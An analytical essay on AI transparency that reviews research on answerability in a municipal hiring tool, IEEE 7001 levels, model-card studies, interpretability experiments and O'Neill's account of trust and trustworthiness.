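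Suppose the tool scores answers about planning, teamwork and budgeting out of 10 each, and advances candidates with at least 20 points in total. One candidate scores 9, 7 and 2, for a total of 18, and the municipality rejects them. With the access described in the real case, the candidate would see only the 18, while recruiters would also see the score for each question, including the 2 for budgeting.

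The candidate wants to know which answer scored lowest. They can't tell from a total of 18, because the scores could have been 9, 7 and 2 or 2, 7 and 9. The recruiter can see that it was budgeting. Learning that planning had scored 9 would give the candidate a partial answer, because the other two scores would have to add up to 9, so planning could not be the lowest.

It is harder to tell the candidate what would have changed the result. Two more points would have been enough, but the candidate presumably wants to know what answer would have earned them. If a language model marks the answers, someone may have to submit a different answer and run the scoring again to find out. The municipality would have had no suitable tools for this.

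An appeal could also be hard to judge because the assessor handling it can't see whether a person or the software did the scoring. In one hypothetical case, a candidate gives hostile answers to two questions and strong answers to the sixteen that follow, yet gets low scores on all of them. The software scores each answer separately, so the hostile answers shouldn't have affected the rest. Human evaluators take earlier answers into account, which might explain the pattern. The provider knows which of them did the scoring, but the process has no step for telling the assessor.

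People with partial access can also be tempted to explain too much. Suppose a candidate learns the scores that went into the municipality's shortlisting meeting. Participants also discussed their broader impressions and did not formally record the reasons for their choices, so the scores may have decided the outcome or hardly mattered. Under a conservative rule from Brännström and colleagues, people may not treat the steps they can see as the explanation if an undescribed path could also have produced the result.

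### One tool in three hiring processes

The municipality could have used the same tool in several ways. It could have let the tool handle applications and check basic requirements, leaving people to assess everyone who met them. It could have replaced the initial human scores with the tool's scores and kept the shortlisting meeting. Or it could have dropped the meeting and interviewed only the candidates the tool ranked highest, so no human assessor would have seen the others.

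The table shows how Brännström and colleagues rated a candidate's ability to get answers, including answers that someone else would have to provide.

| Candidate's question | Existing process, or AI used only for intake | AI scores replace initial human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Was I hired, and if not, where did I drop out? | Yes | Yes |
| What were the criteria? | Partly | Partly |
| How did the criteria affect my result? | Yes | Partly |
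| What would have changed my result? | Yes from the process itself, partly from logs | Yes from the process itself, not from logs |
| What do the logs show about my assessment? | Partly | Partly |

The municipality's own staff stood to lose more. Recruiters and hiring managers could fully answer eight of their ten questions under the existing process. They could still fully answer the same eight if the tool only handled intake, but just two if AI scores replaced their own. A model card for the tool would be the same in both cases, so staff could not learn of this loss from it. Many of the candidate's questions depend on both the tool, which the provider controls, and the process around it, which the municipality controls. EU law also recognises this division of control.

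Brännström and colleagues introduce transparency as a matter of degree, but their formal condition requires an answer to every legitimate question. By that standard, the municipality's process was not transparent to candidates even before it introduced AI, since candidates were rated as only partly able to find out the criteria. The graded version is more useful because it can register partial improvements.

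The assessment did lead to improvements. The municipality introduced logs for informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates human evaluators had scored. Still, this is a single case, and the researchers assigned the ratings themselves. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that was paid to carry out the assessment, although the firm was not paid for the academic research.

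### Answers that nobody understands

Unlike Creel, Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave the recipient's understanding of the answer out of their definition of transparency, for two reasons. First, a clear explanation is useless if the system doesn't contain the information needed to make it true. Second, people's questions arise from their own rights and work, so the answers should already be fairly close to what they understand.

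Because of this omission, the definition can classify a system as transparent to people who have learned nothing about it. If the lender from the earlier example published its neural network's weights and code, the question of whether a lower debt ratio would have changed the decision would count as answerable even for an applicant who didn't know how to run the network.

The recruitment case also casts doubt on the idea that a person's role keeps the answers understandable. One part of the tool collects the candidate's answers and other parts score them separately afterwards, but Brännström and colleagues expect a rejected candidate to imagine a single AI interviewer that judged the conversation as it went along. A candidate who imagines this won't think to ask who or what did the scoring. Comprehension affects which questions people ask as well as how they understand the replies. The researchers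 accept that a recruiter who can open the scores but not interpret them lacks "effective" transparency, and they regard this as the most important gap to fill.

An organisation can check answerability before it buys a system, without testing anyone's understanding. If nobody recorded why a meeting rejected a candidate, even the best-informed reader can't recover the reason. Answerability is therefore more convincing as a precondition for transparency than as a full definition of it.

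### Graded levels in IEEE 7001

A standard can also make transparency relative to an audience by setting a separate scale for each group. The engineering association IEEE does this in IEEE 7001, which covers autonomous systems, including software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems. IEEE published the standard in March 2022 and lists it as active (IEEE, 2022).

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which defines transparency as a transfer of honest information, relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to the recipient. This definition includes comprehension, which Brännström and colleagues leave out. The draft covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The table summarises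 two groups' draft levels for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation or visual guide | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A function that explains what the robot just did | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
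| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools to help visualise the log |

For investigators, each level includes the ones below it, but for users the levels are separate, so a designer can offer a simulation instead of a manual. A system receives a level for each group rather than an overall score. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a fictional robot teddy bear, which reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it has a manual and an interactive guide. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up, and it reaches level 2 for the other three groups.

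An assessor assigns a level by checking whether the required feature is present. This makes the standard practical, but a developer can satisfy level 1 for users by providing a manual, without showing that anyone understood it. The higher levels require robots to explain their actions on request, which was beyond the state of the art in 2021. Language models can now produce such explanations easily, but an assessor would still have to establish that they are true, since the draft's definition requires honesty.

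Complying with the draft also requires only level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading. They want developers to report the level for every group and to use an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels are adequate.

The five groups don't fit everyone, either. When a bank uses a loan recommendation system, the loan officer is the user. The applicant seems to belong to the general public, for whom the lower levels require the system to identify itself as a machine and provide information about the data it collects. An applicant who was refused a loan would not learn why from either disclosure. A newer specification, ISO/IEC (2025), lists the subjects of AI systems as a separate group with its own objectives for explanations.

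Naming an audience may not be enough to determine what it needs. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters sometimes struggled to foresee why a group would want transparency, which made it hard to decide what to require. This is a reason to start from the audience's questions, as Brännström and colleagues do.

### What three audiences report

A survey should be able to detect whether different audiences need different information. Smith and colleagues asked 400 end-users, builders and policymakers about 13 transparency features of generative AI tools, ranging from source citations to independent audits. Respondents rated each feature's importance from 1 to 5 and said whether a tool they used offered it.

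The researchers converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and calculated

gap = average importance − percentage answering "yes" to availability

The availability percentage excludes people who didn't know whether a feature was available. Suppose a feature's average importance is 80 on the converted scale, and 40 people say it is available, 60 say it isn't and 50 don't know. Availability is 40%, so the gap between importance and availability is 40 points. If the people who didn't know counted as lacking the feature, availability would fall to about 27% and the gap would rise to about 53 points.

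This choice matters most for features that concern how companies govern their systems. Of the 400 respondents, 121 couldn't say whether independent audits were available, and 112 couldn't say whether information about training data was. For features that people see while using a tool, such as citations, between 10 and 35 respondents couldn't say.

The average gap between importance and availability was about 35 points for end-users, 22 or 23 for policymakers and 17 to 19 for builders, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Average importance was 82 to 84 in all three groups, so the gaps differed because of availability, which averaged 47% among end-users, 60% among policymakers and 65% among builders. When asked directly, 28% of end-users, 49% of policymakers and 53% of builders said that current practice reflects their needs very well.

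The gap for indications of how confident the system is in its answer was 55 points among end-users and about 30 in each of the other groups. Training data and system prompts (the standing instructions that guide a tool's responses) also had some of the largest gaps in all three groups. The smallest gap overall was 4 points, for citations among policymakers. For privacy information, the gap was 7 points among builders and 25 among end-users. Smith and colleagues suggest that builders know where to find this information, since companies mostly put it in privacy policies and settings menus.

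These results give the relational view mixed support. The three groups mostly wanted the same things, above all accuracy and privacy, so they may need the same information in different forms more often than they need different information. But what people wanted changed with the task. When asking where the magnetic north pole is, 12% of end-users put a statement of the tool's limits among their three most useful features, compared with 44% when asking about a long-lasting headache. The share of builders choosing at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77% when they had to select a model for a product. The same person can evidently need different information for different tasks, so role alone doesn't determine someone's questions.

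The sample can't show how common these views are in general. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and 110 through their professional contacts. All the participants spoke English, 68% lived in the United States or South Africa, and only 12 lived in countries the study grouped as low- and middle-income. Only 56 were policymakers, and they came mostly from the researchers' networks. The paper's main text lists Prolific as the main source of builders, but its appendix lists professional contacts, which makes it harder to judge how typical the builders were. The gaps also measure what people believed their tools offered, and they have no natural unit because they are calculated by subtracting a percentage of people from an average rating. It is safer to use them to compare groups than to treat any particular size as acceptable.

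### Who chooses the audience?

A relational definition has a loophole, because a developer can pick an audience whose questions are easy to answer, answer them, and call its system transparent.

*Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes a system that Portugal's national employment agency uses to predict whether people will remain unemployed for 12 months or more. Job counsellors saw the main factors behind each person's risk score, and officials received an audit for bias. The developers had not considered explanations for the unemployed people themselves, yet someone wrongly rated as low risk could miss out on training or other help, and would have good reason to challenge the rating. Bell and colleagues recommend that designers identify everyone with a stake in a system, and what each of them wants to achieve, before choosing a method of explanation.

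In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should publish what particular readers need for their decisions: financial risks for investors, effects on society for governments, harm to people for civil society groups, and safety and security for researchers. A benchmark score that helps a researcher may mean little to an investor. This is sensible advice for writing reports, but companies already have a commercial reason to satisfy investors and much less reason to satisfy people their systems might harm. The article promotes draft disclosure recommendations from Partnership on AI, which employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope.

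Defenders of the relational view can reply that developers don't get to choose whose questions count. In Brännström and colleagues' account, legitimate questions follow from rights and duties that exist before anyone installs an AI system. They cite the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that other legal rights often determine what transparency requires. A person with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and a person with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors the decision-maker used. A municipality that must treat candidates equally therefore can't make its hiring process transparent just by answering its recruiters' questions. Regulators can also name the audiences. Those in *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, include staff, auditors and the people affected by a decision, with particular attention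 to children and vulnerable groups.

The reply closes the loophole only if someone other than the developer turns those rights and duties into a list of questions. Brännström and colleagues say that their framework doesn't do this, and that many organisations struggle to state their own obligations. In the recruitment case, they used the professional responsibilities of the people they interviewed as a stand-in for legal duties. Those people worked for the municipality or the provider, so the questions attributed to the candidate did not come from actual candidates.

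Existing rights can also be too narrow a guide for lawmakers who are deciding what people should be entitled to know about AI. Brännström and colleagues allow ethical concerns to generate legitimate questions too, which helps, but people will disagree about which concerns qualify. Some important questions also occur to people only after they have seen the facts. Researchers were able to find child-abuse material in widely used training datasets because the data was available, whether or not anyone had listed them as an audience. Even someone who accepts the relational view therefore has reason to want some disclosure that is open to everyone.

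## Does disclosure lead people to understand the system?

Public disclosure may still teach most people very little. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people too readily equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Some of the ten limits they describe concern the amount and timing of information. An organisation can bury important documents among thousands of trivial ones, and a description may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the system. Other limits concern comprehension. When Google's photo app labelled Black people "gorillas", engineers could not say exactly where the error arose, despite complete access to the system.

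Ananny and Crawford accept that outsiders may need a system's code to hold anyone accountable, but argue that seeing the code is not enough, partly because a system's effects also depend on the people and institutions around it. They draw on research in education to argue that people learn about a complex system by interacting with it and watching how it responds. If they are right, people should learn less from a published description of a system than from experimenting with it, and researchers can test this.

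### The failure of mandated disclosure

In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), an essay based on their book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that disclosure laws have failed in many fields, including lending, medical consent and online contracts. They say these laws aim to help people who lack expertise, but those people are the least able to use complex information, and most don't want to read it.

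Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish *overload*, where a single disclosure contains too much, from *accumulation*, where people receive so many disclosures that even a good one gets little attention. For example, the US consumer finance regulator used experiments to design a simpler mortgage form, and it scored well in the lab. But borrowers signing a real mortgage receive at least 50 forms, which can easily exceed a hundred pages.

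Someone who used five AI tools, each with documents as long as OpenAI's on GPT-6 Astra, would need about ten hours to read them all, and would have to start again when the developers released new models.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that lawmakers lose nothing by abandoning disclosure that doesn't work. Bubb, in *TMI?*, a review of their book, finds their account of the psychology convincing but rejects a general presumption against disclosure. He would test which disclosures work. He points out that some disclosures aim to influence people without teaching them, and that the main critique doesn't apply to these. A warning on a cigarette packet can put someone off smoking without explaining how tar damages the lungs.

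### Experts who read on the public's behalf

Defenders of disclosure can reply that most people don't need to read these documents. Researchers, journalists and regulators can read them and tell everyone else what matters, as financial analysts do with company accounts. *Transparent to whom* supports part of this reply, since it concludes that holding algorithms accountable requires a critical audience.

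Ben-Shahar and Schneider anticipate the argument and answer that reliable intermediaries are a substitute for mandated disclosure and can do their work without it. This is plausible for a toaster, which a consumer magazine can buy and test, but much less so for AI, because developers hold many of the important facts. For example, outsiders can only roughly estimate training compute unless developers disclose it.

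The defenders' reply is therefore a good argument for publishing facts, but it changes the goal of disclosure. A journalist who understands a system card can report that a model often gives bad medical advice, and readers can then protect themselves without understanding the model any better. The survey of 400 people by Smith and colleagues is consistent with this account, since far more builders than end-users knew of system cards.

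AI models can now act as intermediaries too. Someone who would never read a 28,000-word document can ask a chatbot what the document says about medical questions. But the chatbot may misreport the document, and it can't report facts that the developer left out.

### What model cards contain

Developers have left a great deal out of model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, which hosted 74,970 models in October 2022. About 43% of the models had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table shows how often the cards covered four topics.

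| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A typical card described some of how the developer trained the model but had no section on its limitations. For most users deciding whether to rely on a model, its known failures are more useful to know than its training settings. Where cards did report evaluations, they tended to give averages for a whole test set instead of separate results for each group. Liang and colleagues identified sections by searching for keywords, so the percentages show how often developers addressed a topic, but some of those sections may say very little.

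The average model card in 2022 had only 191 words, which gave readers too little information to understand the model. These cards came from thousands of developers, many of them individuals, so they are weak evidence of what leading companies publish today. OpenAI's document on GPT-6 Astra is almost 150 times as long as that average. Readers of current system cards may instead have trouble finding the relevant part.

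Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards affected downloads. One of them wrote detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team compared each model's weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group. Downloads rose by 2.2% for the 26 models in the first batch, compared with 2.4% in the control group. They rose by 29% for the 16 models in the second batch (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%).

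The team suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but that explanation is weak because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving. Downloads measure a model's popularity rather than readers' understanding of it. A good card might attract people who never read past the first paragraph, and some readers might learn from a very good card that the model is wrong for them.

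### Having the facts and being able to follow them

A document can also contain the right facts in language that few people can follow. *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (Saxon, Levy and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides disclosure into two components. *Replicability* is how fully a description contains what someone would need to rebuild the system, and *style-appropriateness* is how well a member of the general public could understand the writing. A system's full source code would rate very high on replicability and very low on style-appropriateness.

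Saxon and colleagues measured both components automatically. For style, they used two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. One had received further training on computer science papers, and the other had learned only from general online text. Each version gives a probability for every token in a description, based on the tokens before it. The score is

*C*(*e*) = −Σⱼ log [ *p*(*t*ⱼ | *A*) / *p*(*t*ⱼ | *V*) ]

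where *e* is the description, *t*ⱼ is its *j*th token, *A* is the academic model and *V* is the general one. In words, the formula divides the academic model's probability for each token by the general model's, takes the logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. A higher score means that the text reads less like a research paper.

Suppose the academic model gives the word "encoder" a probability of 0.04 and the general model gives it 0.01. The ratio is 4, so the word contributes −log 4, or about −1.39. If the models give "newspaper" probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 respectively, the ratio is 0.5 and the word contributes about +0.69. The formula adds these contributions without averaging them, so a long description gets a more extreme score than a short one in the same style.

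Two measures of replicability compare a research paper's abstract with its full text. The first is how much of the paper's information a language model recovers when it writes out the paper from the abstract alone. The second is the average similarity between each sentence of the paper and the sentence in the abstract most like it.

Saxon and colleagues applied these measures to 55 abstracts describing systems for the general public, such as news aggregators and language-learning games. They write that replicability and style-appropriateness do not correlate significantly, but their table supports this for only one of the two replicability measures. The recovery measure correlates with style at 0.20, which could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The similarity measure correlates with style at −0.33 (p = 0.014), so abstracts that covered more of the paper tended to read more like academic prose.

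A correlation of that size accounts for only about 11% of the variation, and it is one of 11 in the table, so it is weak evidence of a trade-off between completeness and readability. It is still a reason not to treat the two components as independent. Adding technical detail to a document may well make it harder for lay readers to follow.

Ten lay readers also read each abstract and rated their agreement with statements such as "I understand how this system works." They reported a better understanding of what the system was for (a correlation of 0.38) and how it worked (0.35) when the abstract's style was more accessible. Four doctoral students in the field had separately rated how well each abstract explained the system's task and its inner workings. Lay readers reported a better understanding of how a system worked when the students thought the abstract explained its task well (0.40). The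 students' ratings of how well it explained the inner workings did not correlate significantly with either kind of reported understanding.

Readers' sense of understanding therefore seems to have come partly from the wrong information. Saxon and colleagues call the connection illusory because even a detailed account of the problem of translating French into Arabic doesn't explain how a translation program works. They checked readers' answers only by asking whether certain phrases had appeared in the abstract, and style did not predict how well readers did. Remembering a phrase is also a poor test of comprehension. Readers spent an average of 35 seconds on the task, and researchers had written the abstracts for other researchers, so a careful reader of a document meant for the public might learn more.

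### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Experiments on explanations have used better tests. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model appeared to use two features or eight, and whether participants could see its coefficients.

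The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each of 12 apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted its output significantly better than the other groups. The coefficients were simple enough to remember, at $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

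However, they were no better at using the model. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions about as closely as people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. Most would have done better to accept the model's predictions.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model gave it an unreasonably high price because each extra bathroom added $350,000, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than those who could not, even though they could in principle have used the coefficients to spot it. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices closer to those elsewhere in the United States, produced the same results.

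In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew anything about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. Visible coefficients no longer made a significant difference to how well they corrected the model's error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who had already studied an apartment themselves were more likely to notice its odd layout, while people faced with a display full of numbers overlooked it.

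To test this idea, the fourth experiment showed some of its 800 participants a red message warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who couldn't, but with it the difference essentially disappeared. This supports information overload as the explanation, although the researchers inferred overload from people's estimates rather than measuring it directly. The warning also resembles the kind of disclosure Bubb describes, since it changed people's behaviour without teaching them anything more about the model.

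Disclosing a model's workings can still help experts find its errors, even though it distracted lay people who were trying to price an apartment. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment by reading the coefficients and seeing where the model would fail, and they note that a black-box model would have made this harder.

### Reading an explanation or trying things out

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested how well people understood an algorithm. They built a linear model that used 15 attributes, such as test scores, to sort applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. They randomly assigned 199 people to five groups and gave them a 12-question quiz, which asked what the model would decide in new cases and which changes would help an applicant most. Some attributes had no names,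 so that people couldn't answer from what they already believed about admissions.

| What participants saw | Average score out of 12 | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the attributes (control group) | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles and the model's decisions | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles, decisions and a chart of how each attribute counted | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| A profile they could change, with the resulting decision | 6.9 | 10.0 |
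| A profile they could change, with the decision and the chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues write that all four interfaces significantly improved scores compared with the list, but their table shows this for only three. The fourth, fixed profiles alone, raised scores by 0.55 of a question, with a standard error of 0.45, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

They also report that showing the model's workings raised scores by about one question. That comparison appears to combine the control group with the group that saw only fixed profiles, because the published figures don't add up otherwise. Across the four interfaces, people who saw the chart answered an average of about 0.7 more questions correctly than people who didn't, and people who could change a profile answered about 1.6 more than people who couldn't.

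We would expect this result from Ananny and Crawford's argument. People who could only experiment with the model scored higher than people who could only see its workings. In the terms used for auditors, people learned more from a limited form of black-box access than from a diagram of the model. Experimenting also took longer, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time.

The chart improved people's scores but had no significant effect on how well they *thought* they understood the model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may have made people more aware of how complicated the model was. This result and the findings of Saxon and colleagues are a strong reason to distrust studies that only ask people whether they understand. None of the interfaces significantly changed people's trust, and some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, however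 it worked.

### Showing less at first

Designers can respond to overload by showing people less at first. Springer and Whittaker studied this in *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), using a program that estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only an overall score on a meter. The other also coloured each word by its effect on the score, revealing much more of how the underlying linear model worked.

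In the first of two studies, 100 people tried both versions. They expected the more detailed one to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the coloured words were distracting and undermined the simple rules of thumb they had formed about the program. Based on both studies, Springer and Whittaker recommend *progressive disclosure*, starting with simplified feedback and offering more detail later.

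Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest hiding a model's coefficients until the user asks for them. A system card could likewise start with a page on what the model does badly, then link to the full test results. Lay readers would have less to read, and experts could still see all the details.

A simple version can mislead people by what it leaves out. Springer and Whittaker found that early feedback may help people partly because it hides possible errors. That could make a program easier to learn but give users a false idea of how reliable it is, and developers would have an interest in hiding errors for longer than necessary. The warning about the unusual apartment was also simple, but it drew attention to a likely mistake. A first page that points out likely mistakes is safer than one that is only easy to read.

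### Studies of explanations and studies of documents

Experiments on explanations can show what causes comprehension, because researchers randomly assign people to groups and can check their answers against the model. But the apartment and admissions models had at most 15 inputs, and a complete, accurate account of how each worked fitted on one screen. Nobody can produce such an account of a frontier model. Participants also had to look at the explanation, whereas real users can ignore a system card. The experiments therefore show what disclosure might achieve in unusually favourable conditions, where it still sometimes did harm.

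Studies of documents examine the kind of information that developers publish, but they have used weaker measures of comprehension. Liang and colleagues counted sections and downloads, and Saxon and colleagues relied mainly on readers' own ratings.

Zanwar (2023), in *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process*, tested a disclosure similar to a short model card. Sixty-one participants, 45 of them medical students or professionals, used an algorithm to help them judge whether each of 15 skin lesions was a melanoma. Zanwar told half of them how the developers had built the algorithm, how many cases they had used to train and test it, and how often it was wrong, and told the rest nothing about it.

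The informed group rated their understanding of the algorithm higher before using it (p = 0.045), but they followed its advice about as closely as the other group did. For some participants the algorithm made three noticeable mistakes, and there was no sign that being informed helped these people depart from its advice. These results would be expected if the facts made people feel informed without helping them use the algorithm. But with only about 15 people in each combination of conditions, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it included no quiz to check whether anyone's understanding had improved.

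In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt bring the two kinds of research closer together by designing explanations of training data for end-users. These explanations include some of the same information as a datasheet, but researchers can adapt them to lay readers and test them.

Some researchers include comprehension in their definition of transparency but assess it without testing any users. Schelenz, Segal and Gal (2020), in *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems*, require that users be able to understand what a developer discloses. They turned their definition into a checklist of 23 questions and applied it to Facebook, Netflix, YouTube, Spotify and Amazon. They looked through the sites from one of their own accounts and answered the questions themselves. Because researchers who study transparency are unusually good at reading privacy policies,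 their answers are evidence of what the sites disclosed but tell us very little about whether ordinary users understood it.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A convincing experiment would use a real system and its developer's own document. For example, researchers could randomly assign people to read a popular chatbot's system card, a short layered version of it, or a document of similar length about another product. The unrelated document is needed because people may do better simply from spending time on the task. A fourth group would read nothing and instead try the chatbot for as long as the others spent reading.

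Everyone would then predict how the chatbot would handle new requests, such as whether it would refuse a question or get a calculation right. Because a chatbot's answers vary, the researchers would run each request many times and ask people to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Participants would also use the chatbot for tasks it sometimes fails, including some covered by a warning in the card. If people who read the card checked the answers to those tasks no more carefully than the other participants did, the warning would have had little practical value, even if they could repeat it in a quiz.

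The experiment would need more people than Cheng and colleagues had. With about 40 in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups was about 0.45 of a question. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a question at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need a standard error of about 0.5/2.8 ≈ 0.18. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so on a similar quiz each group would need about 40 × (0.45/0.18)² = 250 people.

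Some participants should receive only a link to the card, as they would in everyday life. Comparing them with the participants who had to read the card would separate two explanations for failure. If neither group learned anything, the developer should rewrite the document or include different facts. If only the people who had to read it learned something, the document is adequate and the problem is lack of attention, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect. If reading the card raised scores by two questions but only one person in ten opened the link, the average gain would be 0.2 of a question, and the study would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to detect it.

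Researchers could test the defenders' reply separately by giving the full card to journalists and specialists, asking each to write a one-page summary, and giving those summaries to another group of lay readers. For comparison, other specialists would write summaries without the card, using only what they could learn by testing the chatbot. If lay readers did equally well with both kinds of summary, Ben-Shahar and Schneider would be right that intermediaries can manage without disclosure, at least for the behaviour in the test. If they did better with summaries based on the card, disclosure would have helped people who never read the card themselves.

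## Does disclosure build trust, and is the trust warranted?

Companies and governments often defend transparency by saying that it builds trust. This could mean that people trust a system more after its developer discloses something about it, that they trust it more because they understand it better, or that disclosure raises trust only in systems that deserve it. These claims need different evidence. For example, if a bank's fact sheet about its model reassured every customer, but nobody understood the sheet and the model was poor, only the first claim would be true.

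Trust is *warranted* when it matches how reliable the system or its developer is. Suppose a clinic uses two diagnostic models, one right 95% of the time and the other 60%. The table uses invented figures to show how often staff follow each model's advice after reading no leaflet, a reassuring leaflet or an informative one.

| | Better model | Worse model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaflet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
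| Reassuring leaflet | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Informative leaflet | 90% | 50% | 70% |

Only the informative leaflet led staff to rely more on the better model than on the worse one. A study that measured only average trust would find that this leaflet had no effect and that the reassuring one worked better.

### Information that people can assess

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned whether the greater accountability and transparency that academics and campaigners were proposing would remedy a supposed crisis of trust. She argued that publishing information removes secrecy but doesn't stop deception, and that people who know their words will become public may write more evasively. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of the influence of her research, describes her view that rules enforcing transparency can undermine trust.

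O'Neill thinks the aim should be to trust the trustworthy rather than to trust more. Clients of the fraudulent investment manager Bernard Madoff trusted him a great deal and lost their money as a result. In the British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*, O'Neill and Bardrick argue that judging whether someone is trustworthy requires judging their honesty, competence and reliability. Transparency only puts content in the public domain. That gives organisations some incentive to meet expected standards, but people with little time or knowledge often can't find, understand or assess the content.

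The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, set a similar standard in its 2012 report *Science as an Open Enterprise*, which called for "intelligent openness", meaning that scientists should make their data accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable by others. If the lender in the earlier example published its neural network's weights, they would be accessible but unintelligible to almost everyone. The statement that the model is right about 80% of the time is intelligible, but readers can't assess it from the figure alone. People who can't check such a claim themselves may reasonably rely on an independent auditor who can.

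O'Neill's argument explains what people need in order to trust well. Whether they trust well once they have it is a question for experiments.

### How much trust rises, and whose

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. They call this moderate, but it accounts for only 4% of the variation in trust. Results differed widely between studies, and Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of that variation to real differences rather than chance, so the average effect is a poor guide to any particular system.

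The same information can affect people differently, even within one experiment. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 learners on an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned the learners to see only their final grade, the grade with a short explanation of the adjustment, or both of these plus the raw peer grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them. Kizilcec then averaged each learner's answers to four questions about the grading into a trust score from 0 to 6.

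| What learners saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when the grade was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and raw peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

A grade counted as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the grade the learner had given their own essay. Among learners who saw only their grade, the disappointed ones trusted the system much less than the satisfied ones did. This gap was absent among learners who read the explanation, but present among those who also saw the raw grades. Kizilcec suggests that the extra information may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the disappointing result, and concludes that designers should provide some transparency, but not too much.

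The figures support this only in part. The gap closed partly because satisfied learners who read the explanation reported less trust than satisfied learners who saw only a grade. Across all learners, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust.

Kizilcec also doesn't report a direct test of whether the explanation raised disappointed learners' trust. The published effect sizes imply that 19 or 20 disappointed learners saw only a grade and about 15 saw everything, including the raw grades. If about 17 saw the grade and explanation, the rise in trust from 3.02 to 3.72 with the explanation is about 1.8 standard errors, just below the usual significance threshold of about 2, and the drop to 2.77 with the raw grades is about 2.3 standard errors. So the evidence that the raw grades reduced trust is slightly stronger than the evidence that the explanation restored it.

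The experiment could not show whose trust was warranted, because a disappointed learner may have written a weak essay or received an unfair grade. Earlier researchers had found that similar algorithms made peer grades about 30% more accurate, so the explanation gave learners a reasonable basis for trust. But the same explanation might also have led them to trust an inaccurate algorithm. The raw grades showed learners how much their graders disagreed, which can be a good reason to trust a grade less.

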